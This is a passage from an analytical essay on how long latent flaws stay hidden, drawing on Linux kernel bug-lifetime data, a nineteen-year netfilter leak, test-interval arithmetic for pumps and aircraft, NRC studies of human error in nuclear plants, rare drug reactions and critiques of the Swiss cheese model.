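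In the 39 cases where developers received a report, fixed the flaw and then announced it, the median time from report to fix was nine days. The fixes are also small. Przymus and colleagues found that half of the commits that fixed kernel flaws added four lines or fewer, while half of those that introduced flaws added 56 or more. So when a flaw lasts several years, most of that time is discovery delay, at least for flaws that maintainers take seriously once they know about them.

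### Counting the bugs that remain

The largest count covers ordinary bugs as well as security flaws in the Linux kernel. Jenny Guanni Qu published it without peer review on the website of the venture fund she works for, in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (2026). Linux kernel developers can add a line beginning "Fixes:" to a commit message to name the commit that introduced the bug. Qu used these lines to find 125,183 pairs of bug-introducing and bug-fixing commits between 2005 and January 2026. The mean lifetime was 2.1 years and the median 0.7. People found 57% of the bugs within a year, but 13.5% lasted more than five years and 4.2% more than ten.

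The bugs in Qu's dataset had much shorter lifetimes than the kernel vulnerabilities that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied, which lasted 4.7 years on average. Only 158 of Qu's records mention a CVE number, and many describe bugs that developers caught soon after making them, some of which may never have reached users. The dataset also omits many fixes, because only about 28% of the kernel commits that mention a fix carry the tag.

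No single discovery rate fits Qu's figures. At a constant rate with a mean of 2.1 years, people would find 38% of bugs within a year, and 9% would remain after five years and under 1% after ten. In Qu's data, people found more bugs quickly than this, but more also lasted very long, as the mixture of easy and hard errors in the previous section would predict. Race conditions seem to be among the hard ones. They occur when two parts of a program use the same data at once and the result depends on which gets there first, so a test can pass many times before the order that causes the failure comes up. Their mean lifetime in Qu's data is 5.1 years, compared with 2.2 for errors in which the program follows an empty pointer, though Qu used a rough method, sorting bugs by keywords in the commit messages. Alexopoulos and colleagues found a similar mean of 5.2 years for timing errors in the kernel.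 This was the longest of their six categories there, but they had far fewer flaws to study and could not rule out chance.

Qu first studied a smaller sample of 9,876 bugs that developers fixed in 2025. They had lasted 2.8 years on average, and 19.4% had lasted more than five years. She concluded that this sample was biased, because developers in 2025 were clearing a backlog of old bugs, and that the full history gave the better figure.

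There is a good case that the true mean is higher than 2.1 years. The full history includes only bugs found by January 2026. A bug that takes ten years to find gets into a twenty-year record only if a programmer introduced it in the first ten years. If programmers introduced bugs at a steady pace, the record would include 95% of those that take one year to find, 50% of those that take ten years and 5% of those that take nineteen. The long-lived bugs are the most likely to be missing, and this unfound-error bias lowers the mean.

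Selecting bugs by the year of their fix largely avoids the problem. If programmers introduce bugs at a steady pace and the project is old enough, the bugs fixed in 2025 include one-year-old, ten-year-old and nineteen-year-old bugs in roughly the right proportions, so 2.8 years is closer to the truth. If programmers introduce more bugs each year than the year before, even 2.8 is too low, because recent bugs are overrepresented. Qu's backlog could make the figure too high if developers made a special effort to clear it in 2025. Her figures for separate parts of the kernel do not settle whether this happened. The mean for networking code is 5.2 years in the 2025 sample and 2.9 in the full history, while for graphics code it is 1.4 in both. Clearing a backlog in networking would produce that pattern, but so would unfound-error bias, which hardly affects bugs that people find quickly.

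Survival analysis, a statistical method from medical research, can correct part of the bias. Przymus and colleagues used it to count a known but unfixed flaw as having lasted at least until the end of the study. The method can't account for flaws nobody has discovered, because they aren't in the data.

### Did anyone find bugs quickly in 2010?

Qu also groups the bugs by the year in which programmers introduced them, and the improvement looks dramatic.

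| Year introduced | Found within a year | Mean lifetime (years) | Bugs in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0% | 9.9 | 1,033 |
| 2014 | 31% | 3.9 | 3,991 |
| 2018 | 54% | 1.7 | 11,334 |
| 2022 | 69% | 0.8 | 11,090 |

She warns that the mean lifetimes are misleading, since a bug introduced in 2022 cannot yet be ten years old. She considers the share of bugs found within a year a fairer measure, and credits the progress partly to better automatic testing.

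The 0% for 2010 is hard to believe. Even if people had found the 2010 bugs at a constant rate with a mean of 9.9 years, they would have found about a tenth of them, or roughly 100 of the 1,033, in the first year. A figure of 0% allows for five at most. Kernel developers must have fixed some of their 2010 mistakes by the end of 2011, but those fixes are probably missing from the record because few developers then wrote the "Fixes:" line. The record also has eleven times as many bugs from 2018 as from 2010, and programmers are unlikely to have made eleven times as many mistakes. The 2010 bugs that do appear are mostly those that survived until more developers wrote the line, which would explain their long mean lifetime. Counting the "Fixes:" lines by year of fix would test this explanation.

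The 69% for 2022 is too high for a different reason. It is a share of the bugs found by January 2026, so it leaves out those that take longer to find. Suppose programmers introduce 100 bugs in a year, and people find 50 within a year, 25 over the next three years and 25 later. After four years, the share found within a year appears to be 50 of 75, or 67%, when it is really 50%. Discovery may well have become faster since 2010, but tagging habits exaggerate the improvement at the early end of the table and unfound-error bias exaggerates it at the recent end.

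### A leak that lasted nineteen years

One of the oldest networking bugs in Qu's record was introduced by a fix for another bug. Netfilter, the part of the Linux kernel that filters network traffic, keeps a table of current connections. Each entry has a counter of how many parts of the kernel are using it, and the kernel frees the entry's memory when the counter returns to zero. In August 2006 the developer Patrick McHardy fixed a deadlock (two processes waiting for each other forever) in the code that lists this table, but his change removed a step that lowered the counter.

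Listing a long table can take several rounds. When one round stops partway, the code records the entry it has reached and adds one to that entry's counter, so that the kernel doesn't free the entry in the meantime. After McHardy's change, the code did not check whether it had stopped at the same entry as last time. If it had, it added one again but later subtracted only one, so the counter could never return to zero and the kernel never freed the entry.

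A stuck counter would usually waste only a little memory. It does more damage when an administrator shuts down a container, an isolated environment for running programs that can have its own network settings. The kernel waits for all the connection entries to disappear before it finishes the cleanup, so one entry with a stuck counter makes it wait forever.

The conditions that triggered the leak were rare. Florian Westphal fixed it in August 2025 by adding the missing check, and he reported that he could reproduce it by running one of the kernel's own test scripts in a loop for about 20 minutes. Qu says the bug lasted nineteen years because nobody ran that test for so long. Nobody can know how often the leak occurred outside a test, because an administrator whose container would not shut down could restart the machine, which would clear the stuck counter and the evidence of the leak.

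In Reason's terms, the missing check was the latent failure, and a listing that stopped twice at the same entry triggered it. Neither the review of McHardy's change nor nineteen years of use exposed the flaw. Qu suggests that code of this kind gets less scrutiny because it works and nobody rewrites it. If so, Alexopoulos and colleagues may be too quick to assume that people search old and older code about equally, and old code may seem more mature than it is partly because fewer people examine it.

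Repairs sometimes introduce flaws. Iannone and colleagues found that developers mostly contribute to vulnerabilities during maintenance, such as when they fix other bugs. Li and Paxson estimated that nearly 5% of security fixes harmed the software in some way and that 7% did not completely fix the vulnerability. Repair delay therefore does not always end with the first fix. Elsewhere in netfilter, a developer noticed in January 2024 that the code failed to check certain field lengths, and he added a check although he could not make the program crash. A year later, a security researcher found a way around the check, and the developers had to fix the code again.

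### Who finds a flaw first?

The commit history records when a project fixed a flaw, but not who knew about it before then. Alexopoulos and colleagues divide a flaw's life into phases. In the second phase, at least one person has found the flaw but nobody has announced it. That person may be a researcher waiting for the fix or an attacker using the flaw. A lifetime of four years may therefore include months or years when someone knew about the flaw but the people who would have corrected it did not.

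Fixing a security flaw prevents all harm only if the fix comes before the first attacker uses the flaw. The formula h/(h + d) from the previous section gives a rough idea of how often defenders are too late, with h as the rate at which attackers find a flaw and d as the rate at which defenders do. If d is 0.24 a year and h is a tenth of that, attackers find one flaw in eleven first. If the two rates are equal, attackers find half of them first. The commit history can be used to estimate d but not h, because attackers have every reason to keep the flaws they find secret, and a flaw they have secretly used may look exactly like one nobody had noticed.

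If flaws are fixed at a constant rate, as the exponential fit suggests, an attacker who discovers one today can expect defenders to take another four years on average to fix it, whether it is a month old or eight years old. The chance that they will fix it within the next year is 22%, or 38% in Chromium, where the mean is two years. These estimates assume that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. In practice, they often use the same tools and read the same research, and a new technique can expose many similar flaws at once, so defenders may be about to find the same flaws as an attacker. Race conditions and other flaws that are hard to find would last longer than average. AI tools that search old code could change how quickly both sides find flaws.

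Attackers can learn about a flaw by reading its fix. In an open-source project, anybody can see a new commit, but most users wait for an announcement before they update. Li and Paxson found that attackers who watched the repositories could often get a head start of weeks to months over users. The head start was much longer in some cases that Sridharkumar and colleagues examined. The developers of one project fixed a flaw in September 2015 without saying that it concerned security, and the National Vulnerability Database did not list it until July 2019. For almost four years, users who relied on the database had no reason to install the fix.

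A flaw can also become public too early, before there is a fix. Sridharkumar and colleagues cite Li and Paxson's finding that 26.4% of flaws still had no fix 30 days after disclosure. Przymus and colleagues cite an analysis of 14,000 vulnerabilities from 1996 to 2006, in which 95% of exploits, the programs attackers use against a flaw, were available within a month of disclosure. These figures are old and come from different sets of flaws, so we cannot combine them into a rate of attack. They show why researchers usually tell developers about a flaw privately and wait for a fix before publishing it.

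## How long do flaws in engineered systems and approved products stay hidden?

Programmers can date a software flaw from the project's history, but nobody records the day a bearing seizes in a standby pump. Operators know only when the pump last worked. If it ran in a test on 1 March and won't start on 1 April, it broke some time in between. The interval between tests therefore limits the exposure time, which is how long a component may have been broken without anyone knowing. Staff choose that interval, so they can decide in advance how long most such failures can stay hidden.

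### Testing a standby pump

Suppose a standby pump breaks at a constant rate of λ failures an hour, and staff test it every T hours and repair it at once if it has failed. As long as failures are rare, the chance of one during an interval is about λT. A failure can happen at any point in the interval, so on average it happens halfway through and goes unnoticed for T/2 hours. The pump is then dead for an average of λT × T/2 hours in every T hours, which as a share of the time is

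average unavailability ≈ λT/2.

If a pump fails on average once per 100,000 hours and staff test it once a year (every 8,760 hours), it is broken about 4.4% of the time, or 16 days a year. With monthly tests, it is broken about 0.4% of the time, or 32 hours a year. These figures are slightly too high, because a pump that has already broken can't break again. The exact expression, 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT), gives 4.3% for the yearly test.

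The dead time matters only if the main pump stops during it. If the main pump stops once every two years on average, the plant has no working pump about once in 46 years with yearly tests and about once in 550 years with monthly tests.

A scheduled test also limits how long a failure can stay hidden. With a yearly test, failures stay hidden for half a year on average and never for more than a year. If people found them at a constant rate, with the same average delay, 14% would still be hidden after a year.

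Testing a pump too often can make it less available, because a pump is usually out of service during its own test. If the pump fails at a rate of λ per hour and is tested every T hours, with each test taking s hours, it is unavailable for about λT/2 + s/T of the time. This is lowest when T = √(2s/λ). For a four-hour test and a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the best interval is about 900 hours (just over five weeks), which leaves the pump unavailable 0.9% of the time. Weekly tests would raise that to 2.5%.

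The formula also assumes that the test exposes every failure. Suppose the monthly test runs the pump for ten minutes, and one failure in ten is a fault that stops the pump only after an hour. Such faults occur once in a million hours, but the test never finds them. Over a twenty-year life, they would leave the pump unfit for a real emergency about 8% of the time on average. A yearly test that found every failure would be better than this monthly one.

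### One failure away

Aircraft manufacturers use the same arithmetic to decide how often airlines must check hidden parts. By convention, a catastrophic combination of failures should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Suppose a backup part fails unnoticed once in 100,000 hours, and the main part, whose failure the crew notices immediately, fails once in 10 million. The plane is lost only if the main part fails when the backup is already broken, which happens at a rate of about 1/10,000,000 × λT/2 per hour, where λ is the backup's failure rate and T is the number of flight hours between checks. To meet the target, the airline must check the backup at least every 2,000 hours. If it waited 20,000 hours, the risk would be nearly ten times the target.

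The check is therefore part of what makes the design acceptable. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls such a check a certification maintenance requirement. The manufacturer identifies it while seeking approval for the aircraft, and an airline can't lengthen the interval between checks as freely as it might for routine maintenance.

A design can meet the target for average risk and still be poor. Suppose the main part fails only once in 500 million hours, but nobody ever checks the backup, which is broken in half the fleet at any time. The average risk is still one catastrophe in a billion hours, yet half the planes are one failure away from catastrophe. If the designers have overestimated the main part's reliability a hundredfold, those planes have no working backup to protect them from the mistake.

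The FAA uses the term "catastrophic single latent failure plus one" for a catastrophe that results from two failures, either of which could be latent. In 2022 it proposed a change to section 25.1309 of its regulations, which covers the safety of systems on large aeroplanes. Manufacturers would have to limit the likelihood of such catastrophes, according to *Consideration Reference Notice of Proposed Change to FAA*, a summary by the training company Sofema Online. The FAA's final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), standardises the criteria for assessing aircraft systems, including flight controls and engines. The FAA cited accidents and incidents in service and the risks of new flight control technology. The rule took effect on 26 September 2024, according to the WTO trade notification *Aviation system safety*.

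Calculations of this kind cover failures that designers have thought of. For example, a manufacturer can use the failure rate of a part that wears out to choose how often to check it. The same method doesn't work for a mistaken assumption in the design, because it has no failure rate and nobody schedules a check for it.

### Human errors in nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tried to count mistakes of that kind, along with errors in maintenance and operation. Its *Review of Findings for Human Performance Contribution to Risk in Operating Events*, published in 2002, covers events at American commercial plants, nearly all from 1992 to 1997. Analysts at a national laboratory in Idaho started with 48 events that carried at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of damage to the reactor core, given what had gone wrong. They set aside 11 in which human performance played no part.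 In the other 37 they found 270 human errors, 220 latent and 50 active. Every one of the 37 included at least one latent error.

An error counts as active if it started the event or occurred in response to it, and as latent if somebody made it beforehand and it had no effect until the event. For example, at the Beaver Valley plant in October 1993, electricians working on a circuit breaker accidentally applied 125 volts to the wrong point. Ten breakers in the switchyard opened, which cut both reactors off from the grid for 15 minutes. The wrong connection was the active error. The latent errors were that nobody had updated the switchyard's trip system to match the plant's electrical load, and that the operations department had no part in planning the work.

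| Where the error arose | Latent | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 31 | 41 |
| Design and design changes | 67 | 3 |
| Maintenance | 54 | 4 |
| Procedures | 25 | 1 |
| Acting on known problems and warnings | 33 | 0 |
| Management and supervision | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 220 | 50 |

Operations is the only category in which active errors outnumber latent ones, which fits Reason's view that active errors come mainly from front-line operators. But operators also made 31 latent errors. At the Haddam Neck plant in Connecticut, for instance, an operator set some valves wrongly, so staff could not monitor moisture in the air supply to a relief valve.

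There are several reasons to treat the ratio of about four to one cautiously. The analysts selected events that were thoroughly documented and had a noteworthy human influence, and they acknowledge that this exaggerates the role of human performance. The total also depends on how finely they divided the errors. Two events, at Indian Point 2 and Oconee 2, contributed at least 40 of the 270 errors. An investigator looking back from an event can nearly always find one more review that somebody should have done better, but only a limited number of people took part in the event itself. Counts like this therefore tend to find more latent errors than active ones, whatever their true importance.

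Other reports offer limited support. An NRC advisory committee cited the four-to-one ratio in 2000, but it relied on preliminary results, apparently from the same analysis. The OECD's nuclear agency reviewed 342 events from 1996 to 1999 and, according to the NRC, found a significant number of latent failures in safety systems.

"Latent" is also broader than "hidden" here. The 33 errors in acting on known problems and warnings include 12 cases in which staff had failed to correct a known fault and 8 in which they had failed to respond to a notice from the industry or their own company. In these 20 cases, most of the delay was repair delay. Excluding them leaves exactly four latent errors for each active one, so the ratio hardly depends on them. But 41% of the events involved a failure to respond to trends, notices or design problems, so better detection alone would not have prevented all of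 the events.

### From five days to 25 years

The NRC study's findings do not include an average age for the latent errors, but its event descriptions give dates for some of them. The table lists six of these errors, along with an aviation case that *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) retells from the official investigation.

| Flaw | When it arose | When someone recognised it | How | In time? |
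|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haddam Neck: wiring error in the protection of the outside power supply | During construction or soon after | 24 June 1993 | First test that tripped the breakers | Partly: the test cut off outside power, but the reactor was shut down |
| Oconee 3: two level gauges sharing one component | In the design | By 1980 | Staff identified the weakness | Yes, but nobody fixed it, and a pump suffered damage in 1997 |
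| Millstone 2: valves that might jam when needed | In the design; a 1989 review missed it | January 1995 | New engineering review | Yes |
| D.C. Cook 1: wrong setting on a pump's overload relay | March 1995 | 12 September 1995 | The pump cut out during a test | Yes |
| South Texas 1: paint in an emergency generator's fuel pump | Late December 1992 | 20 January 1993 | Monthly test | Yes |
| Point Beach 1: misplaced cable in an emergency generator | Early February 1994 | 7 February 1994 | Extra running under load | Yes |
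| Eastern Air Lines L-1011: missing oil seals | The night before a flight in May 1983 | After the engines lost oil in flight | Failure in use | No, though the plane landed safely |

Several of these cases depart from the assumptions behind the test-interval formula. The Haddam Neck plant dates from the late 1960s, so the wiring error was about 25 years old. Staff had tested the protection before, but never in a way that tripped the breakers, so the test interval for this fault was effectively the plant's whole life. When a test did trip them, the plant lost all its outside power. The reactor was already shut down, which made this one of the safest times for the failure to happen, but its cooling system stopped for a time. Both emergency generators started as they should.

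At D.C. Cook, a pump ran at full flow for seven minutes before an incorrectly set relay stopped it, so a five-minute test would have missed the error. The technicians who had set the relay six months earlier were qualified, but they had been trained long before.

At South Texas and Point Beach, maintenance staff caused the fault. Painters working on the South Texas generator let paint run into the fuel pump, and the metering rods stuck. At Point Beach, a technician removed a slightly damaged cable during the generator's annual service, fitted a new connector to its end and put it back in the wrong position, where it could touch a rotating part. The original damage had posed no threat to the generator. When maintenance introduces a fault just after a test, the fault lasts for the whole interval until the next test, whereas the formula assumes it lasts for half the interval on average. A brief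 check immediately after the work removes most of the extra exposure, but only if it can detect the fault. The check at Point Beach did not include looking for interference while the generator turned.

Staff discovered the problem with the Point Beach cable after five days, and only through a series of chance events. They had taken the plant's other emergency generator out of service, so the rules required them to test the remaining one every day. During a test an unrelated fuel pump malfunctioned, and they left the generator running without a load while they repaired the pump. When they later ran it under load to clear carbon from the exhaust, they saw its power output begin to fluctuate. Both reactors were at full power, and neither generator was fit for use.

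Shared mistakes like the painting also weaken the case for duplicate equipment. Suppose a plant has two generators, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours, and staff test both on the same day each month. If the failures are independent, both generators will be out of service together about 0.002% of the time. Now suppose a contractor disables both in the same way once in twenty years, and they stay out of service for half a month on average until the next test. That adds about 0.2% of the time, over a hundred times as much as the independent failures. According to the NRC, errors during a common task disabled two generators at South Texas.

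The valves at Millstone were meant to let water recirculate after an accident, but trapped pressure could hold them shut even though no part was broken. Engineers considered this possibility in a 1989 review and wrongly concluded that the valves were not susceptible. A new review found the error in January 1995. A review that misses a flaw probably makes it harder to discover than if there had been no review, since engineers have less reason to examine something a colleague has already cleared.

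At Oconee 3, two gauges measured the water in a tank against the same reference pipe. Staff had recognised this flaw by 1980 and proposed solutions, but nobody carried one out. On 3 May 1997 the pipe partly drained through a wrong fitting, and both gauges showed a steady 55.9 inches for an hour and three quarters while the tank ran low. A pump that drew on the tank was damaged. Seventeen years after the company discovered the flaw, the operators said they hadn't known the gauges shared a pipe.

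### How much can a list of cases show?

An average of the delays in the table would be meaningless, because the table includes only flaws with a recorded date, and an error on a mechanic's work card is easier to date than an engineer's unspoken assumption. Most of the 220 latent errors in the NRC study have no date.

The study gives a rough idea of how flaws came to light. For 23 of the 37 events, the analysts had models that let them calculate the risk. They treated events that upset the plant, for instance by shutting down the reactor, differently from those in which somebody found broken or degraded equipment before any upset. The counts imply that about 14 of the 23 events upset the plant, and that people found the problem before any upset in the other nine, or roughly two in five.

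That share probably understates how often tests succeed. A routine test that finds one stuck valve rarely produces an event with a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage, so it usually doesn't enter the sample. The sample also leaves out flaws that tests had missed and nobody had found by the time of the study. This is unfound-error bias again, and it makes tests look more successful than they are. The study provides no way to measure the size of either effect.

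The correction window also depends on which harm is considered. The operating crews brought all 37 events under control, and none damaged a reactor core, so every error was discovered in time to avoid the harm that the safety systems exist to prevent. Many were discovered too late to avoid smaller harms, such as a damaged pump or a loss of power. A sample of accidents that destroyed a reactor would suggest that the same kinds of error are discovered too late.

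### Flaws that look like carelessness

The Eastern Air Lines case shows that a flaw can cause trouble repeatedly before anyone recognises it. The plane, a three-engine Lockheed L-1011, was flying from Miami to Nassau when all three engines lost oil pressure. Two engines stopped, and the third failed at about the time the crew landed safely. The crew had suspected an electrical fault, because it seemed impossible for three engines to fail together.

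The night before, mechanics had replaced the chip detector in each engine, a part that screws in and catches metal fragments. Rubber O-rings stop oil from leaking around it. The work card called for new O-rings, but the mechanics had always taken detectors from the foreman's cabinet with the rings already fitted, so they simply initialled that line. That night the cabinet was empty. They got detectors from the stockroom in sealed, semi-transparent packets marked as ready for use, and installed them in poor light without noticing that the rings were missing. They ran the engines to check for leaks, but the card did not specify for how long, and they stopped too soon.

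The rings were missing for only a night, but Woods and colleagues point to older latent failures that combined when a cabinet was empty. Somebody other than the mechanics fitted the rings without signing for it, the stockroom supplied detectors without rings, and nobody had specified how long the leak test should last.

Eastern had already had eight incidents with defective O-rings or badly fitted detectors. Its engineering director learned from other airlines that they used essentially the same procedure without the same engine shutdowns, so he concluded that the procedure was sound and the mechanics had made mistakes. The FAA also blamed individual mechanics. The comparison was sensible, but it covered only written procedures, which Eastern's mechanics were not following. Their customary way of working was safe only as long as somebody stocked the cabinet. Nobody recognised what the earlier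 incidents had exposed, so counting the discovery delay only up to the first visible trouble would make it look far shorter than it was.

Woods and colleagues describe a similar example involving a new automatic controller that doctors used to deliver drugs during heart surgery. Setting it up took about eleven steps. One of them, closing a clip on the tubing, had no visible connection with the rest, and the instruction appeared on a single page of a 40-page manual. Doctors often left it out. The device gave no sign that anything was wrong, and doctors could check only by taking the whole assembly apart. After an incident in which the omission played a part, researchers watched doctors set up the device and found that the step was still easy to forget.

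Each omission looks like one doctor's lapse. Someone has to compare many doctors, or watch them work, to see that the design makes the lapse likely. The product's maker may be best placed to do that, but only if hospitals report the lapses, and a doctor who blames himself has little reason to report his own.

### Rare harms in approved products

Regulators approve some products after trials on a limited number of people, and that number largely determines which harms can stay hidden. Suppose a drug causes a serious reaction in one patient in 10,000, and 3,000 patients take it in trials. The chance that none of them has the reaction is 0.9999^3000, or 74%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the trials would need about 30,000 patients. The regulator can therefore approve the drug without knowing about the reaction, even if both it and the drug's maker do everything properly.

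How soon a reaction is discovered after approval depends on how unusual it is. If 200,000 people take the drug each year, about 20 of them will have the reaction. If it is a rare kind of liver failure, doctors may connect it with the drug within months. If it is a heart attack, and 1% of these patients would have one in any year anyway, the 20 extra cases are added to about 2,000 others. Chance alone makes that total vary by about 45 from year to year. Even someone who knew the normal rate exactly would have to add up cases for about 20 years before the excess was twice the likely chance variation.

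Both reactions harm the same number of people, but one takes perhaps forty times as long to discover. Investigators discover either one sooner when more patients take the drug, although the drug harms more people in the meantime. Better records help more with the common kind of harm, because investigators can then compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not.

To measure how often approved products turn out to have hidden flaws, researchers have to list every product approved in certain years, including those that never gave trouble, and follow them all for the same length of time. Suppose they follow 200 products for ten years, and regulators add a serious new warning to 40 of them, half within three years. Then 20% of the products had a flaw that came to light within ten years, and 10% had one that came to light within three. The median delay of three years applies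 only to the 40, because the other 160 include both safe products and products whose flaws nobody has noticed.

The NRC study has no equivalent of the 200, because it covers only latent errors that contributed to a significant event, and nobody counted the ones in the same plants that did not. Estimating how long a typical latent error lasts would require thoroughly checking a sample of valves, relays, procedures and calculations chosen before anything had gone wrong with them.

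## Can hidden errors be found before they do harm?

Checking a sample of valves and procedures would show how many latent errors a plant contains only if inspectors could recognise one before it had played a part in an accident, and several safety researchers doubt that they could. Every organisation has a procedure that somebody could have written better or a shift that managers could have staffed more generously, and after an accident an investigator can call any of them a latent failure. Reason recognised this problem in 1990, writing that for the pathogen idea to have any value, researchers would need a general set of indicators of a system's health and evidence clearly connecting those indicators to accidents in many kinds of system.

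### The objection from hindsight

In *How Complex Systems Fail*, Cook (1998), a doctor who worked on patient safety at the University of Chicago, argues that no complex system runs without latent failures. Such systems keep going because they have backups and because staff work around the trouble. No single flaw is enough to cause an accident, so people treat each one as minor. After an accident, people know the outcome, and the same flaw seems like something they should have noticed. Cook also holds that the mix of flaws changes constantly, so the same accident is already very unlikely to happen again, and that measures to prevent a repeat usually make the system more complicated.

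In *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?*, Young, Shorrock and colleagues (2004) criticise the investigation of a runway accident at Bangkok. On 23 September 1999 a Boeing 747 with 391 passengers ran off the end of a wet runway, without serious injuries. The captain had told the first officer, who was flying, to abandon the landing and climb away. About four seconds later the captain changed his mind and pulled back the thrust levers without saying so. The Australian investigators used Reason's model and listed shortcomings in the airline's procedures and training for waterlogged runways. Young and colleagues argue that the captain's action set off the whole event, and that an investigator will find room for improvement in any organisation.

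They have a point about emphasis, but they go too far in saying that none of the latent failures matter if the captain acted irrationally. His decision put the plane on a wet runway, but its ability to stop there may still have depended on how well the airline had prepared its crews for standing water.

In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, an essay for a volume in Reason's honour, Hopkins (2023) separates a sufficient cause, which inevitably leads to the accident, from a necessary or "but-for" cause, without which the accident would not have happened. Every accident has infinitely many but-for causes (an injured worker would have been safe if he had stayed at home that day), so Hopkins argues that investigators should keep only those that somebody could have controlled. He agrees that hindsight distorts judgements of blame by making reasonable decisions look negligent, but he thinks it helps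 prevention because investigators can see things that the people involved did not know.

Hopkins was answering the safety writer Sidney Dekker, who has moved some distance from Reason's views. Dekker's earlier paper *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents* cited Reason approvingly and argued that human error should be explained rather than used as an explanation. By 2015, according to Hopkins, Dekker was questioning retrospective analysis altogether, on the grounds that the past cannot fully determine the future. Hopkins is right that investigators can learn how to prevent accidents without being able to predict them. But his reply does not meet the condition Reason set in 1990, that people should be able to identify latent failures in advance.

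Young and colleagues summarise doubts that Reason himself raised at two conferences in 2003. He said that remote causes, such as an organisation's policies, are common to many systems, and that a longer inquiry is likely to find more of them. He added that they are present in normal times as well as before accidents, and that only causes closer to the event distinguish the two situations.

Reason's observation about normal times is less damaging than it sounds, because a latent failure can be worth correcting even if it is useless for predicting accidents. Latent failures are by definition present when nothing is going wrong. Suppose no ferry in a fleet has a light on the bridge to show whether the bow doors are open. We can't use the missing light to predict which ferry will capsize, since they all lack it, but fitting lights could still save one.

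Whether a latent failure can be found early also depends on its kind. Some flaws break a clear requirement, and an inspector can find them at any time. Young and colleagues mention the Waterfall rail accident in Australia. An inquiry afterward examined the train's deadman pedal, a device that should stop the train if the driver collapses, and found that the weight of a driver's legs was enough to hold it in its normal running position. Anyone could have discovered this before the accident by resting a similar weight on the pedal. By contrast, nobody can say exactly how tight a timetable or how small a crew must be to count as a flaw. To call either a latent failure in advance, we need evidence that it makes accidents more likely.

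### Do any indicators predict accidents?

Reason cites one encouraging result, from a 1983 study in which the Swedish researcher Urban Kjellén compared safe and unsafe companies that were otherwise alike. The companies differed most in how much their top managers cared about safety, and next in whether they had an effective system for collecting safety information. Reason doesn't report how large these differences were. Managers who care about safety probably also pay for better information, so the comparison cannot show whether the information itself prevented accidents. Nor does it show that a poor score in one year predicts an accident in a later one.

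Reason and others tried to build the indicators he had asked for. Larouzee and Le Coze describe Tripod, a method that Shell funded from the late 1980s, which used "General Failure Types" as indicators. They also describe a method that Reason and Wreathall's consulting firm developed for British Airways' engineering division. Companies bought these methods, which shows that managers found them useful but not that the scores predicted anything.

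Larouzee and Le Coze defend Reason's model mainly as a picture that helps people from different professions talk about accidents. They also suggest that some of its critics wanted to build reputations or sell rival methods. They may be right, but Reason sold consulting services too, and we can't judge from either side's motives whether the indicators work. It is also uncertain how well the model works as a shared picture. Larouzee and Le Coze report a 2005 survey by Thomas Perneger in which only 30% of health professionals familiar with the model identified an active error as one of its holes. Disagreement about what counts as a hole makes it hard to count holes before an accident.

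In a 2006 review for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, Reason and two co-authors conceded that no standard scientific method could refute the Swiss cheese model. Reason added that he had never meant it to be testable in that way. The concession applies to the general idea that accidents happen when weaknesses line up, which fits any accident, but not to the narrower claim that plants with bad audit scores will have more accidents, which could easily turn out to be false.

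That claim is hard to test because serious accidents are rare. Suppose 100 plants have one serious accident a year between them, and the 50 with the worse audit scores really have twice the accident rate of the others. After nine years we would expect six accidents in the worse half and three in the better half, but even if both halves were equally safe, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 70 accidents, or 70 years of records. They could get an answer sooner by counting minor injuries, but a plant with few falls and cut fingers may still have a broken emergency cooling system.

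Errors stay hidden for several reasons, and a method that exposes one kind may be useless against another. A safety team can therefore do more when it knows why a particular kind stays hidden.

### Rare triggers

Some flaws stay hidden because the conditions that would expose them seldom occur. Reason's examples of local triggers include the unusually cold night before the Challenger launch and the generator tests that operators ran at Chernobyl just before an annual shutdown. Testers can create unusual conditions instead of waiting for them. In stress testing, they run equipment or software under heavier loads or harsher conditions than normal. In fuzzing, they feed a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and watch for crashes.

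Both methods fit years of ordinary use into a short test. Suppose a program fails on one input in a million and its users enter 1,000 a day. The first failure will take 2.7 years on average to appear, but a test machine that tries 1,000 inputs a second will reach it in about 17 minutes on average. The looped test that reproduced the nineteen-year-old netfilter leak worked the same way.

Random inputs are less effective when only one exact value triggers a flaw. If that value is a four-byte code, trying all 4.3 billion possibilities at 1,000 a second takes about 50 days. Many modern fuzzers therefore record which parts of the program each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach a new part, and make small changes to those. If the program checks the code one byte at a time, each correct byte lets the input reach a new part. Finding each byte takes about 256 tries on average, so the fuzzer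 needs roughly 1,000 tries for the whole code.

Combinations of conditions are harder to test. With 20 conditions that can each be on or off, there are over a million combinations. Eight well-chosen tests are enough to try all four on/off settings of every pair of conditions, but a flaw that appears only when three or four conditions occur together can go undetected. Accidents in well-defended systems tend to require several conditions at once.

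A fuzzer also needs a way to tell that a result is wrong. A crash is an obvious sign, but the payroll program would not crash. Random staff records would soon include somebody with two contracts, and the program would calculate a believable contribution from only one of them. To catch the error, the tester has to add a rule that every correct answer must satisfy, such as that a person's contributions equal a fixed percentage of everything the authority paid them. The first record with two contracts would then fail the test. The tester can write that rule without thinking of second contracts, but she has to take total pay from a source other than the faulty lookup.

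### Faults that backups hide

Other faults stay hidden even when the faulty part is needed often, because another part does its job. Testing the whole system reveals little about these faults. Suppose a plant has four safeguards, any one of which can contain a disturbance, and each is broken 10% of the time, independently of the others. A test of the whole system will fail on average once in 10,000 attempts, yet at any moment there is a 34% chance that at least one safeguard is broken.

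Staff have to test each safeguard on its own, and the interval between tests then limits how long a fault can stay hidden. Cases from nuclear plants suggest that this works when the test puts the same demand on the equipment as real use would. The monthly generator test at South Texas did this, but the earlier tests at Haddam Neck did not.

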